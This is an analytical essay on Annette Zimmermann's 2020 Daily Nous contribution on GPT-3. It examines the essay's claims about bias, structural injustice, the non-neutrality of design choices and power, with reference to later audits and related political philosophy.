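# Annette Zimmermann's 2020 Essay on GPT-3, Justice and Power

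## The essay and the symposium it appeared in

"If You Can Do Things with Words, You Can Do Things with Algorithms" is a short essay by Annette Zimmermann, a political philosopher who works on artificial intelligence. The philosophy site Daily Nous published it on 30 July 2020 in *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, a set of nine pieces that Zimmermann edited. All nine are about GPT-3, a language model from the company OpenAI. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write.

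Much of the public debate that summer was about whether a language model understands, is intelligent or is conscious (the mind question). Zimmermann's essay is mainly about justice. It argues that a model like GPT-3 reproduces the inequalities of the society whose writing it learned from, that technical fixes alone will not remove them, and that people should decide which social practices are worth keeping before automating them. Some readers draw a stronger conclusion, known here as the priority claim, that the political effects of language models deserve attention before the mind question.

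### GPT-3 and who could use it

OpenAI's researchers first described GPT-3 in May 2020, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). They reported that it had 175 billion parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. The largest earlier model of a comparable design had 17 billion, and GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion. The architecture had hardly changed since GPT-2, so the novelty was mostly in scale. The training text came from a large crawl of the web, supplemented by pages gathered from links, two collections of books and the English Wikipedia. The researchers cut the crawl from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, partly by keeping pages that resembled texts they already considered to be of high quality.

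GPT-3 was unusual in how little preparation it needed for a new task. Developers who wanted a program to translate or answer questions normally fine-tuned a general model, training it further on thousands of examples of that one task. With GPT-3, a user could type a few English sentences with their French translations, add one more English sentence, and let the model continue the pattern, with no change to its parameters. The model could usually take in between 10 and 100 such examples at once.

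GPT-3's results were uneven. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it answered 64.3% of questions correctly from an instruction alone and 71.2% after seeing a batch of examples, beating fine-tuned models that also had no documents to consult. On Natural Questions, a similar test, it scored only 29.9% with examples, while the better fine-tuned system scored 36.6%. It also did poorly at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Brown and colleagues' most widely repeated finding was that human readers had difficulty telling GPT-3's news articles from those written by people.

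OpenAI did not publish the model. In its launch announcement of 11 June, OpenAI (2020) offered access through an API, a service in which a customer's software sends text to the company's computers and gets a continuation back. Anyone could ask to join the private beta, but VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* reported that OpenAI would admit only customers it considered qualified, and that access would be free for the first two months. OpenAI reserved the right to cut off users for harassment, spam, radicalization or astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign). In answers last updated that September, the company explained why it sold access and kept the model: the income would pay for research, few organisations could afford to run such a large model, and the company could withdraw access from people who misused it.

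In July 2020 a single firm decided who could use GPT-3 and for what. Even a commenter on the symposium who wrote a long and knowledgeable note about the model's architecture remarked that they had access only to GPT-2. By late September OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications and had agreed to license the technology to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products. The waiting list ended in November 2021, according to *OpenAI Ends GPT-3 API Waitlist* (2021). It is a little surprising that Zimmermann's essay does not discuss these terms of access, since they were the most visible form of power over the model at the time.

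The excitement came from the people who did get access. In July, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* collected examples of the model's output, such as songs, press releases, technical manuals and guitar tabs. The examples also included a web developer's demonstration that the model could lay out a page from a request for a button that looks like a watermelon. The programmer John Carmack said he felt "a slight shiver" when he learned that it could more or less write code. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the hype "way too much" and pointed to the model's silly mistakes. The magazine's headline praised the model's performance but denied that it had a mind, and Zimmermann quoted it in the first lines of the introduction to the symposium.

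### Nine essays at short notice

Zimmermann thanked the contributors for producing their remarks "on very short notice". The introduction also describes the series as brief thoughts meant to prompt discussion, not fully worked-out position papers. This matters when testing the essay's argument, because Zimmermann covers several steps in a clause each, where a journal article would need pages, and at one point simply refers to having argued the matter elsewhere.

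The nine pieces are divided into three groups. David Chalmers, Amanda Askell and Carlos Montemayor wrote the pieces in "Consciousness and Intelligence." Zimmermann's essay is in "Power, Justice, Language," with essays by Justin Khoo and Regina Rini. C. Thi Nguyen, Henry Shevlin and Shannon Vallor wrote the pieces in "Creativity, Humanity, Understanding." All nine writers were academics except Askell, who worked at OpenAI and had co-written the paper that presented GPT-3.

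The contributors disagreed about whether GPT-3 has a mind. Chalmers was inclined to grant it at least a weak form of intelligence and was open to its having some very simple consciousness. He found it harder to say whether GPT-3 understands anything, because it never connects its words to perception and action. Askell doubted that anyone could say whether it understands language without a more precise account of understanding, and thought it better to ask too early than too late what would count as a sign of sentience in such a system. Montemayor held that real communication depends on attention that speakers share and direct at their surroundings, and judged GPT-3 to be far from having this kind of attention. Vallor described understanding as a lifelong social labour that no single clever performance can amount to, and thought that neither GPT-3 nor its next, more powerful version could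 achieve it.

Political worries extended beyond the middle group. Khoo argued for regulating bots that flood public debate, and Rini imagined a public sphere in which nobody can tell, or cares, which voices are human. But Nguyen, writing about art, feared that large institutions would train their models on crude measures of success such as clicks, and Shevlin mentioned propaganda and the replacement of creative workers. Even Chalmers listed bias, lost jobs and deception among the questions GPT-3 raises before turning to the philosophy of mind. None of the nine argued that one kind of question must be settled before the other is taken up.

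By the time of the essay, Zimmermann had earned a doctorate at Oxford (2018), held a postdoctoral fellowship at Princeton, and become a lecturer at the University of York and a fellow in technology and human rights at Harvard, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Dr. Annette Zimmermann*. Zimmermann is now an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and held the interim chair in political philosophy at Bayreuth in the 2025/26 academic year, according to re:publica's *Annette Zimmermann*. Zimmermann has continued to write about the politics of AI, publishing *The Political Philosophy of Data and AI* (2022) with Kate Vredenburgh and Seth Lazar, and a first book, *Democratizing AI*, in August 2026.

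### What Zimmermann argues

The essay begins with a joke at London's expense, from a text GPT-3 wrote after the artist Mario Klingemann gave it a title, "The importance of being on Twitter", the name of the English humorist Jerome K. Jerome and the single word "It". The text starts with a narrator who goes on holiday to the seaside and finds the whole place "twittering like a starling-cage". Zimmermann calls the result plausible, "delightfully obnoxious, even", and agrees that GPT-3 is shockingly good, but also calls it "predictably bad in at least one sense". The model learned from people's writing and reproduces their racial and gender bias, as OpenAI's own lists of the words it used for men and for women showed.

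For Zimmermann, this makes the problem moral, social and political as well as technological. Zimmermann then writes, in the sentence that gives the essay its title, that just as people act by speaking, "we can do things with algorithms and machine learning models." The wording alludes to *How to Do Things with Words*, the book based on J. L. Austin's 1955 Harvard lectures. Austin (1962) drew attention to utterances that neither describe nor report anything and are not true or false, because to utter them is to perform an action. Someone who says "I do" at a wedding, for example, is entering into a marriage rather than reporting on one.

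Zimmermann does not name Austin or develop the comparison. A natural reading is that an algorithm's output, like a performative utterance, can change a person's situation as well as describe it. For example, a court that relies on a "high risk" score may treat the defendant differently from then on. The actor in Zimmermann's sentence is "we", so the comparison does not depend on whether the model means anything by its words.

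Zimmermann argues that a model working in language calls for attention to more than distributive injustice, which is an unfair division of goods such as money, jobs or loans. Relational injustice is a wrong in how people stand to one another, such as domination or unequal status. Representational injustice is a wrong in how a group is depicted or described, and the word lists are a likely example. Zimmermann also mentions communicative and ontological injustice without defining either. Judging by the discussion that follows, the ontological kind probably concerns which categories of people a society recognises.

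Structural injustice underlies all of these. It is the unfair disadvantage that ordinary institutions and practices together produce, even when no individual intends it. Zimmermann holds that technology alone cannot fix it, and that computer science, mathematics and statistics do not supply all the concepts needed to analyse it. In support, the essay cites a survey by Su Lin Blodgett and three co-authors, which found that research on bias in language technology drew too little on existing work about language and social hierarchy. It also cites a 1988 guide for students at MIT's AI laboratory, which recommended linguistics to anyone working on language and described philosophy as "the hidden framework in which all AI is done".

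The same guide told students to read the linguist George Lakoff, and Zimmermann borrows an example from him. Stepmothers, surrogate mothers, biological mothers and working mothers are all mothers, but no set of conditions for being a mother is uncontested. The philosopher Sally Haslanger had argued that defining such a category always involves both assumptions people have absorbed without noticing and deliberate political judgements. Zimmermann applies this to software. A developer who builds a system to score offenders' risk of committing new crimes must first decide what "high risk" means and how to measure it. Prevailing social practices affect that decision, and therefore which groups may unjustly get the label. Software can also show bias when it translates pronouns. Turkish uses "o" for both "he" and "she", and until shortly before the essay, translating a female doctor and a male nurse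 into Turkish and back with Google Translate produced a male doctor and a female nurse.

Zimmermann concludes that nobody can simply assume that design choices are normatively neutral, meaning that they take no side on what is good or just. Zimmermann also makes the stronger claim that even a perfect model would produce unjust results once it was put to use in an unjust world. Zimmermann admits that these problems did not begin with GPT-3, but argues that a powerful language model might "supercharge" inequality because of its scale.

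The essay's proposed remedy is a form of conceptual engineering, which means deliberately revising what a concept covers so that it serves a purpose better, in this case justice. Since people can criticise and contest social practices, they can do the same with the use of language, and Zimmermann wants that debate to happen before automation speeds the practices up. The essay does not say who should take part or how the debate should end.

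Developers often measure a language model by how close it comes to human performance. Zimmermann accepts this comparison when the issue is machine consciousness and understanding, as in a Turing test, where a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, but thinks it makes little sense for questions of justice, because the human record is "at least in part" underwhelming and the status quo is a poor standard to aim at. The essay ends with three questions: what purpose a given AI tool serves, how its use shifts power in society or reifies it (hardens an existing arrangement until it looks natural), and whether redefining the problem would bring more justice than making better decisions within it.

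Zimmermann never explicitly writes that power matters more than mind. The running text mentions political power only at the very end, where Zimmermann asks what AI does to it, and the earlier argument is about justice and language. Zimmermann introduces even justice as something people care about "amongst other things". In a summary for a Princeton blog the following month, *GPT-3 Raises Complex Questions for Philosophy and Policy*, Zimmermann repeated the passages on bias, injustice and categories but left out the closing questions. In the same post, Zimmermann told policymakers that they would need a clear-sighted assessment of what GPT-3 can and cannot do, and then quoted Rini, Chalmers and Vallor on whether it has a mind or understands anything.

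## Why a language model cannot be politically neutral

Zimmermann makes a case against neutrality that consists of five claims, although the essay does not number them:

1. A language model reproduces patterns in the human writing it learned from.
2. The categories in that writing, such as "mother" or "high risk", are socially contested.
3. Designers therefore take sides when they settle which version of a category a system uses.
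4. Even a flawless model gives unjust results if people use it in an unjust world.
5. The scale of a powerful language model makes all of this worse.

"Political" here refers broadly to which groups gain or lose money, standing or a chance to be heard, so a model could treat rival parties evenly and still not be neutral. The first three claims are about what goes into a model. The fourth does not depend on them and would hold even if a developer removed all prejudice from the model.

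### What models learn from human writing

The essay's evidence for the first claim is a test in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. Brown and colleagues gave the model openings such as "He was very" and "She would be described as" and had it generate 800 short continuations of each. They used a standard program for tagging parts of speech to find the descriptive words, and counted how often each occurred with male and with female pronouns.

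Brown and colleagues listed the words most skewed towards one gender. Zimmermann misreads these as the words that GPT-3 "used most frequently" for men and for women, and the later summary for Princeton CITP repeats the phrase. Most of the listed words were rare. "Lazy" occurred 14 times with male pronouns and "pregnant" 10 times with female ones, while the average across all the words counted was 17.5 for men and 23.9 for women. Only three of the twenty listed words were above average: "personable" (22) for men, and "gorgeous" (28) and "beautiful" (158) for women.

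A list of the most frequent words would probably have looked much duller. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports a similar test of a 530-billion-parameter model, in which almost 80 of the 100 most frequent adjectives were the same for men and women. The mistake does not ruin Zimmermann's point, since skew is a better measure of bias than frequency, but it could make readers think that GPT-3 normally called men lazy. Oddly, the essay leaves out "beautiful", the one word that was both common and strongly skewed.

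The same paper contains better evidence. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations, and for 83% of them the model was more likely to continue with a male word than a female one. If they used natural logarithms, their average scores imply that a male word was about three times as likely. Adding "competent" before the occupation raised that ratio to more than eight, while adding "incompetent" left it at about three.

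Researchers had found similar associations in simpler systems. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) examined GloVe, a program that represents each word as a list of numbers computed from the words that tend to appear near it. The text came from the web and contained 840 billion words, according to Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*. The researchers adapted a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair words, replacing reaction times with the closeness of the words in GloVe. Flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words, male names were closer to careers and female names to family, and African American names were closer than European American names to unpleasant words.

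Some of these associations were also accurate. In Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases*, Narayanan reported that the closeness of 50 occupation words to feminine words predicted the share of women in each job. A model can therefore learn a true fact about an unequal society as easily as a prejudice, and the statistics don't distinguish between them.

Zimmermann's example of the Turkish pronoun "o" comes from this research. The pronoun is genderless, so an English translation has to add a gender, and Google Translate added the stereotypical one.

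Models newer than GPT-3, GloVe and that version of Google Translate make a similar mistake. In *ProText* (2026), a set of long texts for testing how models handle gender, models added "she" to passages about a nurse and "he" to passages about a doctor when the original had no gendered pronoun. Other recent audits show a more complicated pattern than copying.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, told 14 models to act as hiring managers and decide which applicants should get a phone interview. They wrote 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs in the United States. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. Only their names differed, with one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, approved the White names 2.12 percentage points more often, compared with a gap of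 1.6 points in an earlier field experiment on big American employers. Of the 13 later models, four showed no clear difference and nine approved Black names more often, by up to 3.01 points, although two of those nine results were no longer significant after a correction for running many tests. GPT-3.5-turbo also approved men more often, while ten of twelve later models approved women more often.

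Gao and colleagues suspect that the change comes from the training developers give a model after it has learned from text. They did not test this directly, and a single model is weak evidence for a claim about all models released in 2023.

Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, asked four models to invent workers in 41 American occupations, usually 10,000 for each, and compared the results with official labour statistics. On average, the share of White workers was 31 percentage points too low and the share of Black workers 9 points too low, while the shares of Hispanic and Asian workers were 17 and 12 points too high. Among the workers generated by Google's Gemini 2.5, 99.9% of housekeepers were Hispanic and 85% of software developers were women, although women are only 20% of real software developers.

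Zimmermann wrote that GPT-3 learned from people's writing and "ends up reproducing just that". This is too simple for newer models, which can weaken, strengthen or reverse a pattern found in society. The first claim therefore needs weakening. The third gains support, because the direction of a bias now seems to depend partly on what developers do after the initial training.

### Who decides what a category covers

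How "mother" is defined, Zimmermann's example from Lakoff, determines who counts as one. A definition based on giving birth excludes stepmothers, while one based on raising a child excludes a woman whose baby someone else adopted. Haslanger's point that such definitions involve political judgement matters in practice when, for example, a hospital has to decide who can consent to a child's treatment.

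The label "high risk" in criminal justice works the same way. The data cannot determine what it means, so a developer has to decide whether the risk is of a new offence, a new arrest or a new conviction, how many years it covers, and how likely the event must be to count as high risk.

A language model is a harder case because nobody writes a definition of "mother" into it, and the essay gives this difference little attention. But developers do define some categories, such as the high-quality writing that Brown and colleagues used to filter GPT-3's training text. They trained a classifier to recognise it, using Wikipedia, books and web pages gathered from upvoted links as good examples and unfiltered web pages as the contrast. The classifier's scores helped decide which pages GPT-3 learned from. People whose way of writing is rare in the good examples presumably had less influence on the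 model.

Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, give another example, the category "offensive". Programs for detecting toxic language scored tweets with features of African-American English as more offensive than other tweets. In one experiment they cite, people were significantly less likely to label such a tweet offensive if the researchers had first given them a few lines of instructions about differences in dialect, so what the category covered depended partly on the instructions.

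Zimmermann cites a survey by Blodgett and colleagues on the neglect of social hierarchy. Of the 146 papers it covers, 32% gave no apparent moral reason for their concern about bias, and Blodgett and colleagues argue that the neglect leads researchers to measure what is convenient. African-American English has consistent grammatical rules, but many people regard it as bad English, and its speakers suffer for this in schools, in courts and when looking for housing. A researcher who treats the dialect merely as unusual data may notice that a program makes more errors on it but miss that the errors continue a long-standing disrespect for its speakers.

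Zimmermann concludes, cautiously, that nobody can simply assume a design is neutral, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that it is. The stronger claim that every design choice favours one side is false for purely technical settings, such as how often a training run saves its progress. It is much more plausible when a system has to handle a contested category such as gender in some way. A program translating a genderless Turkish pronoun can write "he" or "she", avoid gender or show both versions, and leaving the program unchanged in 2017 meant that it kept translating doctors as male. Van der Linden and colleagues face a similar choice over what to compare their models with. They use labour statistics but warn against treating them as an ideal, because an accurate picture of the workforce can make inequality look natural, while a balanced one can hide it.

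A defender of neutrality could reply that a developer can have neutral reasons, even if the effects are uneven, by relying only on principles that people of different politics share. Equal treatment of identical applications is a good candidate, and Gao and colleagues appeal to it when they object to gaps in either direction. But some people reject even this principle because they think employers should give extra weight to applicants from groups that have suffered discrimination. Making the choices that are easiest to justify to everyone is probably as close to neutrality as a developer can get.

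### A perfect model in an unjust world

Zimmermann's boldest claim is that "even a perfect technological model" would produce unjust results in an unjust world. The essay gives no example, but two invented ones make the claim easier to judge.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 200 who will commit an offence. Police watch the second group more closely, so they catch 30% of the offenders in the first group and 60% in the second. If they arrest nobody else, they make 60 arrests in the first group and 120 in the second. A model that predicted arrests perfectly would rate the second group as twice as risky, at 12% against 6%, although the two groups offend at the same rate. If a judge used the model to refuse bail, an offender would have a 70% chance of avoiding the high-risk label in the first group and a 40% chance in the second.

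The judge wants to know about offences, but the model predicts arrests and misses 140 offenders in the first group and 80 in the second. A perfect predictor of offences would find 200 in each group, and the disparity would disappear. Such a predictor would be hard to build because nobody has a record of the crimes that police failed to detect.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people apply for loans. Past discrimination in jobs and housing has left the second group with smaller savings, so an illness or a lost job more often leads to default. In the first group, 50 people would default, and in the second, 150 would. A perfect model identifies exactly these people, and a lender who follows it turns away 5% of the first group and 15% of the second. The objection fails here because the label measures who would default, which is what the lender wanted to know, and the model makes no mistakes. But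 the lender still turns away three times as many people from the group that suffered the discrimination, and because they cannot borrow to buy a house or start a business, the gap in savings may well continue.

Zimmermann could still call the refusals unjust while accepting that the lender has shown no prejudice and that a loan that ends in default can ruin the borrower, since structural injustice does not require a wrongdoer. A more serious objection is that the claim is too general. Even in a very unjust world, a perfect detector of unpaid wages would help people whose employers had cheated them. The loan model could also help the second group if a government used it to decide who should get a grant. It would be safer to say that a perfect model *can* produce unjust results, depending on how people use its predictions. Zimmermann later developed this point with Chad Lee-Stronach.

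### Injustice in words, and at scale

The loan example is about distributive injustice. Zimmermann does not define the other four kinds on the essay's list, but the audits and the survey contain possible examples. Portraying nearly every housekeeper as Hispanic is a representational injustice. Communicative injustice is probably about who can speak and be heard, as when a platform removes harmless tweets because its filter misjudges a dialect. If speakers of that dialect then have to change how they write to stay on the platform, they are adapting to a standard that other people set, which is a relational injustice. A possible example of ontological injustice is that fewer than 1% of the workers invented for van der Linden and colleagues were multiracial, although the format allowed it.

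These kinds of harm overlap. Blodgett and colleagues, for example, count failing to recognise a group's existence as a representational harm, so the ontological kind may not be separate. But the longer list guards against the common habit of justifying research on stereotypes by their hypothetical later effects. Many of the papers in their survey did this, citing effects on decisions such as the screening of job applications, which few of them measured. Blodgett and colleagues argue that a demeaning portrayal is harmful even if nobody loses a job over it.

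The essay's last claim, about scale, concerns how many people a model affects, not how many parameters it has. In fact, Brown and colleagues found some early signs that larger models were less prone to bias. In a test of working out whom a pronoun refers to, the largest version of GPT-3 was the most accurate and the only one that did better with female than male pronouns when the pronoun referred to the person doing the job.

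Reach matters because an applicant rejected by one prejudiced manager can try another company, but this is little help if every company uses the same model, or different models that make the same judgements. Van der Linden and colleagues found that three of their four models had similar demographic defaults, which they call "algorithmic monoculture". According to Gao and colleagues, virtually all Fortune 500 companies use screening software from Workday. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

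But scale multiplies good effects too, so it makes things worse only when the model's effect is already bad. A developer who removes a bias from a widely used model removes it everywhere at once, which nobody could do for a bias shared by thousands of managers.

### Who may redesign the categories

Zimmermann wants people "to engineer conceptual categories that mitigate conditions of injustice". In practice, developers are best placed to do this, because they choose the training text, write the labelling instructions and shape the model's behaviour afterwards. This is a problem for the proposal, because a company that decided what "mother" or "offensive" meant for everyone who used its model would have a great deal of power over them, even if its definitions were good. Blodgett and colleagues quote a description of dominant groups seeking "the right to decide what words will mean", and conceptual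 engineering by a few companies could look much like that.

Governments are not obviously a safer choice. Blodgett and colleagues recommend working with the communities that a system affects, which is closer to Zimmermann's call to "deliberate and argue", but members of a community also disagree. People need some agreement about what is unjust before they can tell which version of a category would reduce injustice, but their disagreements about justice are partly disagreements about the categories.

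Engineers can avoid much of this trouble by choosing categories that fit the task. A school form can ask who may collect a child instead of asking for the mother's name, and a translation program can show both "he" and "she" for a doctor and let the user choose. Neither requires a company to decide what a mother is or which gender doctors are. Larger choices need some public authority behind them, which Zimmermann's later work on democratic control addresses.

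Researchers also disagree about whether such changes damage a model's representation of meaning. In the post for Princeton CITP, Narayanan warned that removing biased associations from a model's representation of language "necessarily harms meaning", and suggested changing how, or whether, a system acts on them. Hal Daumé, who later co-wrote the survey of bias research, objected in the comments that maleness is not part of the meaning of "doctor", however strong the correlation. Bryson answered that a term's meaning is exactly the expectations people have for its use. Narayanan's suggestion is attractive because it works whichever of them is right. For example, a translation program can contain the information that most nurses are women without using it to choose a pronoun.

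### What technical correction can do

A developer can agree with Zimmermann that technology alone will not fix structural injustice and still argue that technical correction reduces harm. The hiring audit supports this argument. At GPT-3.5-turbo's rates, 10,000 applicants with Black names would get about 212 fewer interviews than 10,000 equally qualified applicants with White names. For GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, Gao and colleagues found no significant gap by race or gender. If developers' later training explains the difference, they reduced the gap without labour market reform.

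The audit's design also shows the limits of such a correction. The two applicants in each pair had the same education and work history, so the test cannot detect injustice that has already affected what people can put on an application. A model that showed no gap in the audit could still reject a larger share of real Black applicants if fewer of them had been able to attend a good school.

Corrections can also go wrong. Most of the later models in the audit approved Black names more often, though the aim was presumably equal treatment. Gemini's racial mix was close to that of the real workforce in most occupations, but not for housekeepers and cooks. Blodgett and colleagues also worry that making incremental fixes means accepting without question that a system should exist and leaving decisions about it to technologists.

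In *The Injustice of Fairness*, Davis and Williams reject efforts to make algorithms fair, which they hold have been unsuccessful. They propose "algorithmic reparation", which aims at repair and redress. Their verdict looks too sweeping given the hiring results, but repair suits the loan example, where the prediction is accurate and there is no error to correct. A lender who wanted to make up for past discrimination would have to accept losses from lending to some people who will default, or pay to improve their circumstances first.

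## Purpose, power and the choice not to deploy

Zimmermann closes the essay by asking what a tool is for, how its use shifts or entrenches power, and whether redefining the problem would do more for justice than improving the decision. The essay does not apply these questions to a case, but a relevant one arose two weeks later. The British government had cancelled school-leaving exams because of the pandemic, and an algorithm helped to set the grades that decide university places. In an interview in Princeton Engineering's *When It's Best to Let A.I. Go Unused* (2021), Zimmermann said that the algorithm marked down about 40% of grades. Students at schools that had improved quickly did especially badly, because the algorithm relied on those schools' weaker past results and had no good way of measuring uncertainty.

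Better statistics could have reduced these errors. *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust* (2024) uses the term "algorithmic reformism" for stopping at fixes like this, which redesign an algorithm but leave the requirements it has to satisfy unchanged. Officials wanted to keep grades in line with earlier years, which is a reasonable aim for a national system but gives an individual student little reason to accept a lower grade. The algorithm also took away some of the students' power, since they could no longer change the outcome by doing well in an exam. Officials could have redefined the problem as how universities should choose students that summer. Universities could have relied on teachers' grades, set their own tests or offered more places. After teenagers protested in the streets, the government went back to teachers' grades, which had the drawback of being much higher than in earlier years.

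### What "power" could mean

Zimmermann does not define power in the essay. The term could mean power over people through decisions about them, such as a judge's or a lender's, power over public speech, or power over which systems get built and for whom. The essay's example of risk scores fits the first meaning, although a language model seems at least as likely to affect public speech.

The 2022 journal issue that Zimmermann edited with Vredenburgh and Lazar includes papers on several of these topics. Creel and Hellman argue that arbitrary decisions become a moral problem when many institutions use the same criteria, though an arbitrary decision does not in itself wrong an individual. Vredenburgh argues that opaque algorithms make workers less free, mainly because managers gain control over information and workers cannot find out why their workplace runs as it does. Christiano argues that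 targeted messages threaten political equality because some citizens get less reliable information from the people around them and are easier to manipulate.

On the direction of the technology, Zimmermann and colleagues point out in the introduction that familiar ideas of legitimacy assume a state with authorised officials, while much power now belongs to "democratically unauthorised corporations". In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) object to the aim of building autonomous systems that outperform people, because they think pursuing it tends to concentrate power and decisions "in an engineering elite".

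A policy can reduce one kind of power and increase another. If a government had forced OpenAI to publish GPT-3, the company would have lost some control over the technology, but anyone with the hardware to run the model could have used it to flood public debate with generated text. Anyone who asks whether a tool shifts power therefore also needs to say whose power they mean, and over what.

### Asking before anyone builds it

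*Technology Can't Fix Algorithmic Injustice*, which Zimmermann, Di Rosa and Kim published in Boston Review six months before the GPT-3 essay, gives a fuller account of who should control AI. They complain that talk of far-off AI distracts from present systems, and they call for democratic oversight before and after deployment. In a passage quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes, they argue that people cannot properly hold anyone to account after deployment unless society as a whole, "not just tech industry employees", can first ask whether to use AI in a domain at all. They add that there may be systems nobody should deploy, however much developers improve them.

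In an interview with Schulte in *The Algorithmic is Political*, Zimmermann calls this the non-deployment argument and states it more cautiously. If using algorithms in some domain moves society further from justice, there is "a strong presumption against" using them there. That presumption can be overcome. Zimmermann rejects equally firmly the view that all AI does harm and the view that its spread is inevitable and therefore not worth criticising. "Stop Building Bad AI", a 2021 Boston Review essay, continues the argument. Boston Review's *Redesigning AI* summarises it as a demand to think "above all about purpose", ahead of profit or performance. In *The algorithmic is political*, a later conversation about that essay, Zimmermann and Lord (2024) discuss the "learned helplessness" that comes from seeing AI development as inevitable.

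The claim that improving a tool may not help is most convincing for one that Stanford researchers built to predict from a photograph whether someone is gay. Zimmermann told Princeton Engineering that even an accurate version would do expressive harm, because it repeats the old pseudoscientific idea that a face reveals a person's character. A simpler objection is that a more accurate tool would be more dangerous in a country that punishes homosexuality.

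Purposes can also change after a tool is built. Zimmermann's example is Face++, a program that scores people's beauty from the proportions of their faces. It looks silly and nobody has to use it, but its developer, the Chinese company Megvii, also worked with Huawei to test a "Uighur alarm" for identifying members of a persecuted minority. Asking in advance what a tool is for therefore includes asking what else its makers could do with the same methods.

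It is difficult to justify the purpose of a general model beforehand. According to The Ideas Letter's *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, the writer Evgeny Morozov objects that nobody can specify AI's future in advance, so people should explore it through many competing experiments. If they had to justify a purpose first, they might never discover what the technology is good for. GPT-3 partly supports this objection, since outside users found many of its uses. But Zimmermann's question is about "a given AI tool" and "a given set of tasks", so it can be asked about each application. A court can ask why it wants a model to score defendants even if the model's developer had no particular use in mind.

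### Why an accurate prediction does not settle the decision

Not deploying a system is the most drastic answer to the question about purpose. In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) consider what people should do if they use an algorithm anyway. They argue that deferring to it in a structurally unjust society is procedurally unfair, regardless of the results.

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach start from the principle, which goes back to Aristotle, that a fair procedure treats like cases alike. They imagine an American mortgage lender whose model accurately predicts who will default. One applicant is a single mother whose career has gaps because she could not find affordable childcare. The model treats her the same as an applicant with equal credit risk who has not suffered a comparable disadvantage. They think this is a mistake because the model leaves out the injustice that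 explains the mother's risk. They call structural injustice a confounder, a hidden cause of both the data in her application and her actual chance of default. Removing race and gender from the data does not help much, since postcodes and employment histories carry much of the same information.

A formula shows why they think more mathematics cannot settle the matter. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a fairness condition that can be written as

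D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) measures, from 0 to 1, how different applicants x and y are in ways relevant to the loan. M(x) gives the probabilities of approval and refusal for x, and D measures how far apart two applicants' probabilities are. Somebody has to make a moral judgement to choose d. If the lender decides that the mother and the other applicant are alike, d is 0 and they must have the same chance of approval. If the lender counts her disadvantage and sets d at 0.3, their chances may differ by up to 30 percentage points.

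Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach describe the condition as making the two distances equivalent, but it only sets an upper limit. Even with d at 0.3, the lender could give both applicants the same chance. So although the formula can require similar treatment of similar cases, it cannot require the different treatment the mother needs. Correcting this mistake strengthens their argument, because the formula helps her even less than they suppose.

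Their remedy is a duty of caution. A lender who relies on the model's output alone to form a belief about how to treat an applicant commits "doxastic negligence", meaning carelessness about belief, even if the belief is right. The lender should consider other options, such as a different rate, and ask whether a refusal would hurt one applicant more than another. If it is unclear how far injustice has held an applicant back, the lender should give them the benefit of the doubt while gathering more information.

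Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach expect the complaint that so much caution would paralyse institutions. They reply that efficiency has little value when it sustains injustice, and that a lender can suspend judgement and still act, for example by approving more loans to disadvantaged groups. Their own premise that decision-makers' biases are more likely to fit existing injustice than to oppose it raises a harder problem. It gives a lender good reason not to jump to conclusions, but also a reason not to give loan officers more discretion. A general rule in favour of disadvantaged applicants leaves less room for such bias, though it needs a limit because some of the extra loans would end in default.

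The paper also covers justice more than democratic control. The lender has the duty to deliberate, and the applicant gets a more thoughtful decision but no vote on whether lenders should use such models.

### Young, Kalluri and Lazar

Zimmermann takes the idea of structural injustice largely from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. Young's best-known example, in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), is Sandy, a single mother who faces homelessness even though her landlord, employer and letting agents all follow the normal rules. Young concluded that everyone whose ordinary actions help sustain such a situation shares a responsibility to change it. Zimmermann agrees that citizens share this responsibility, but told Schulte that people should also hold particular companies and governments to account for what they build and buy. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach add duties, which Young did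 not emphasise, about what decision-makers may believe.

Young also wanted theorists to pay less attention to who gets what and more to who takes part in decisions. Others have applied this idea to algorithms. *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (Kasirzadeh, 2022) draws on feminist political philosophy to criticise the ideals of distribution behind mathematical measures of fairness. Naudts (2024) uses Young's account of democracy to propose institutions through which people can express their needs online and have others hear and recognise them.

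The closest match to the essay's question about power is "Don't ask if artificial intelligence is good or fair, ask how it shifts power", an article by the AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri. Nature published it on 7 July 2020, about three weeks before the symposium, but Zimmermann's notes do not cite it. Kalluri thinks "good" and "fair" are so vague that a company can apply them to almost any system, and wants the people AI affects to shape it. Zimmermann keeps justice as the standard and makes power one question among three. This seems better, because one needs some idea of justice to tell a good shift of power from a bad one, though Kalluri is clearer about who should gain power.

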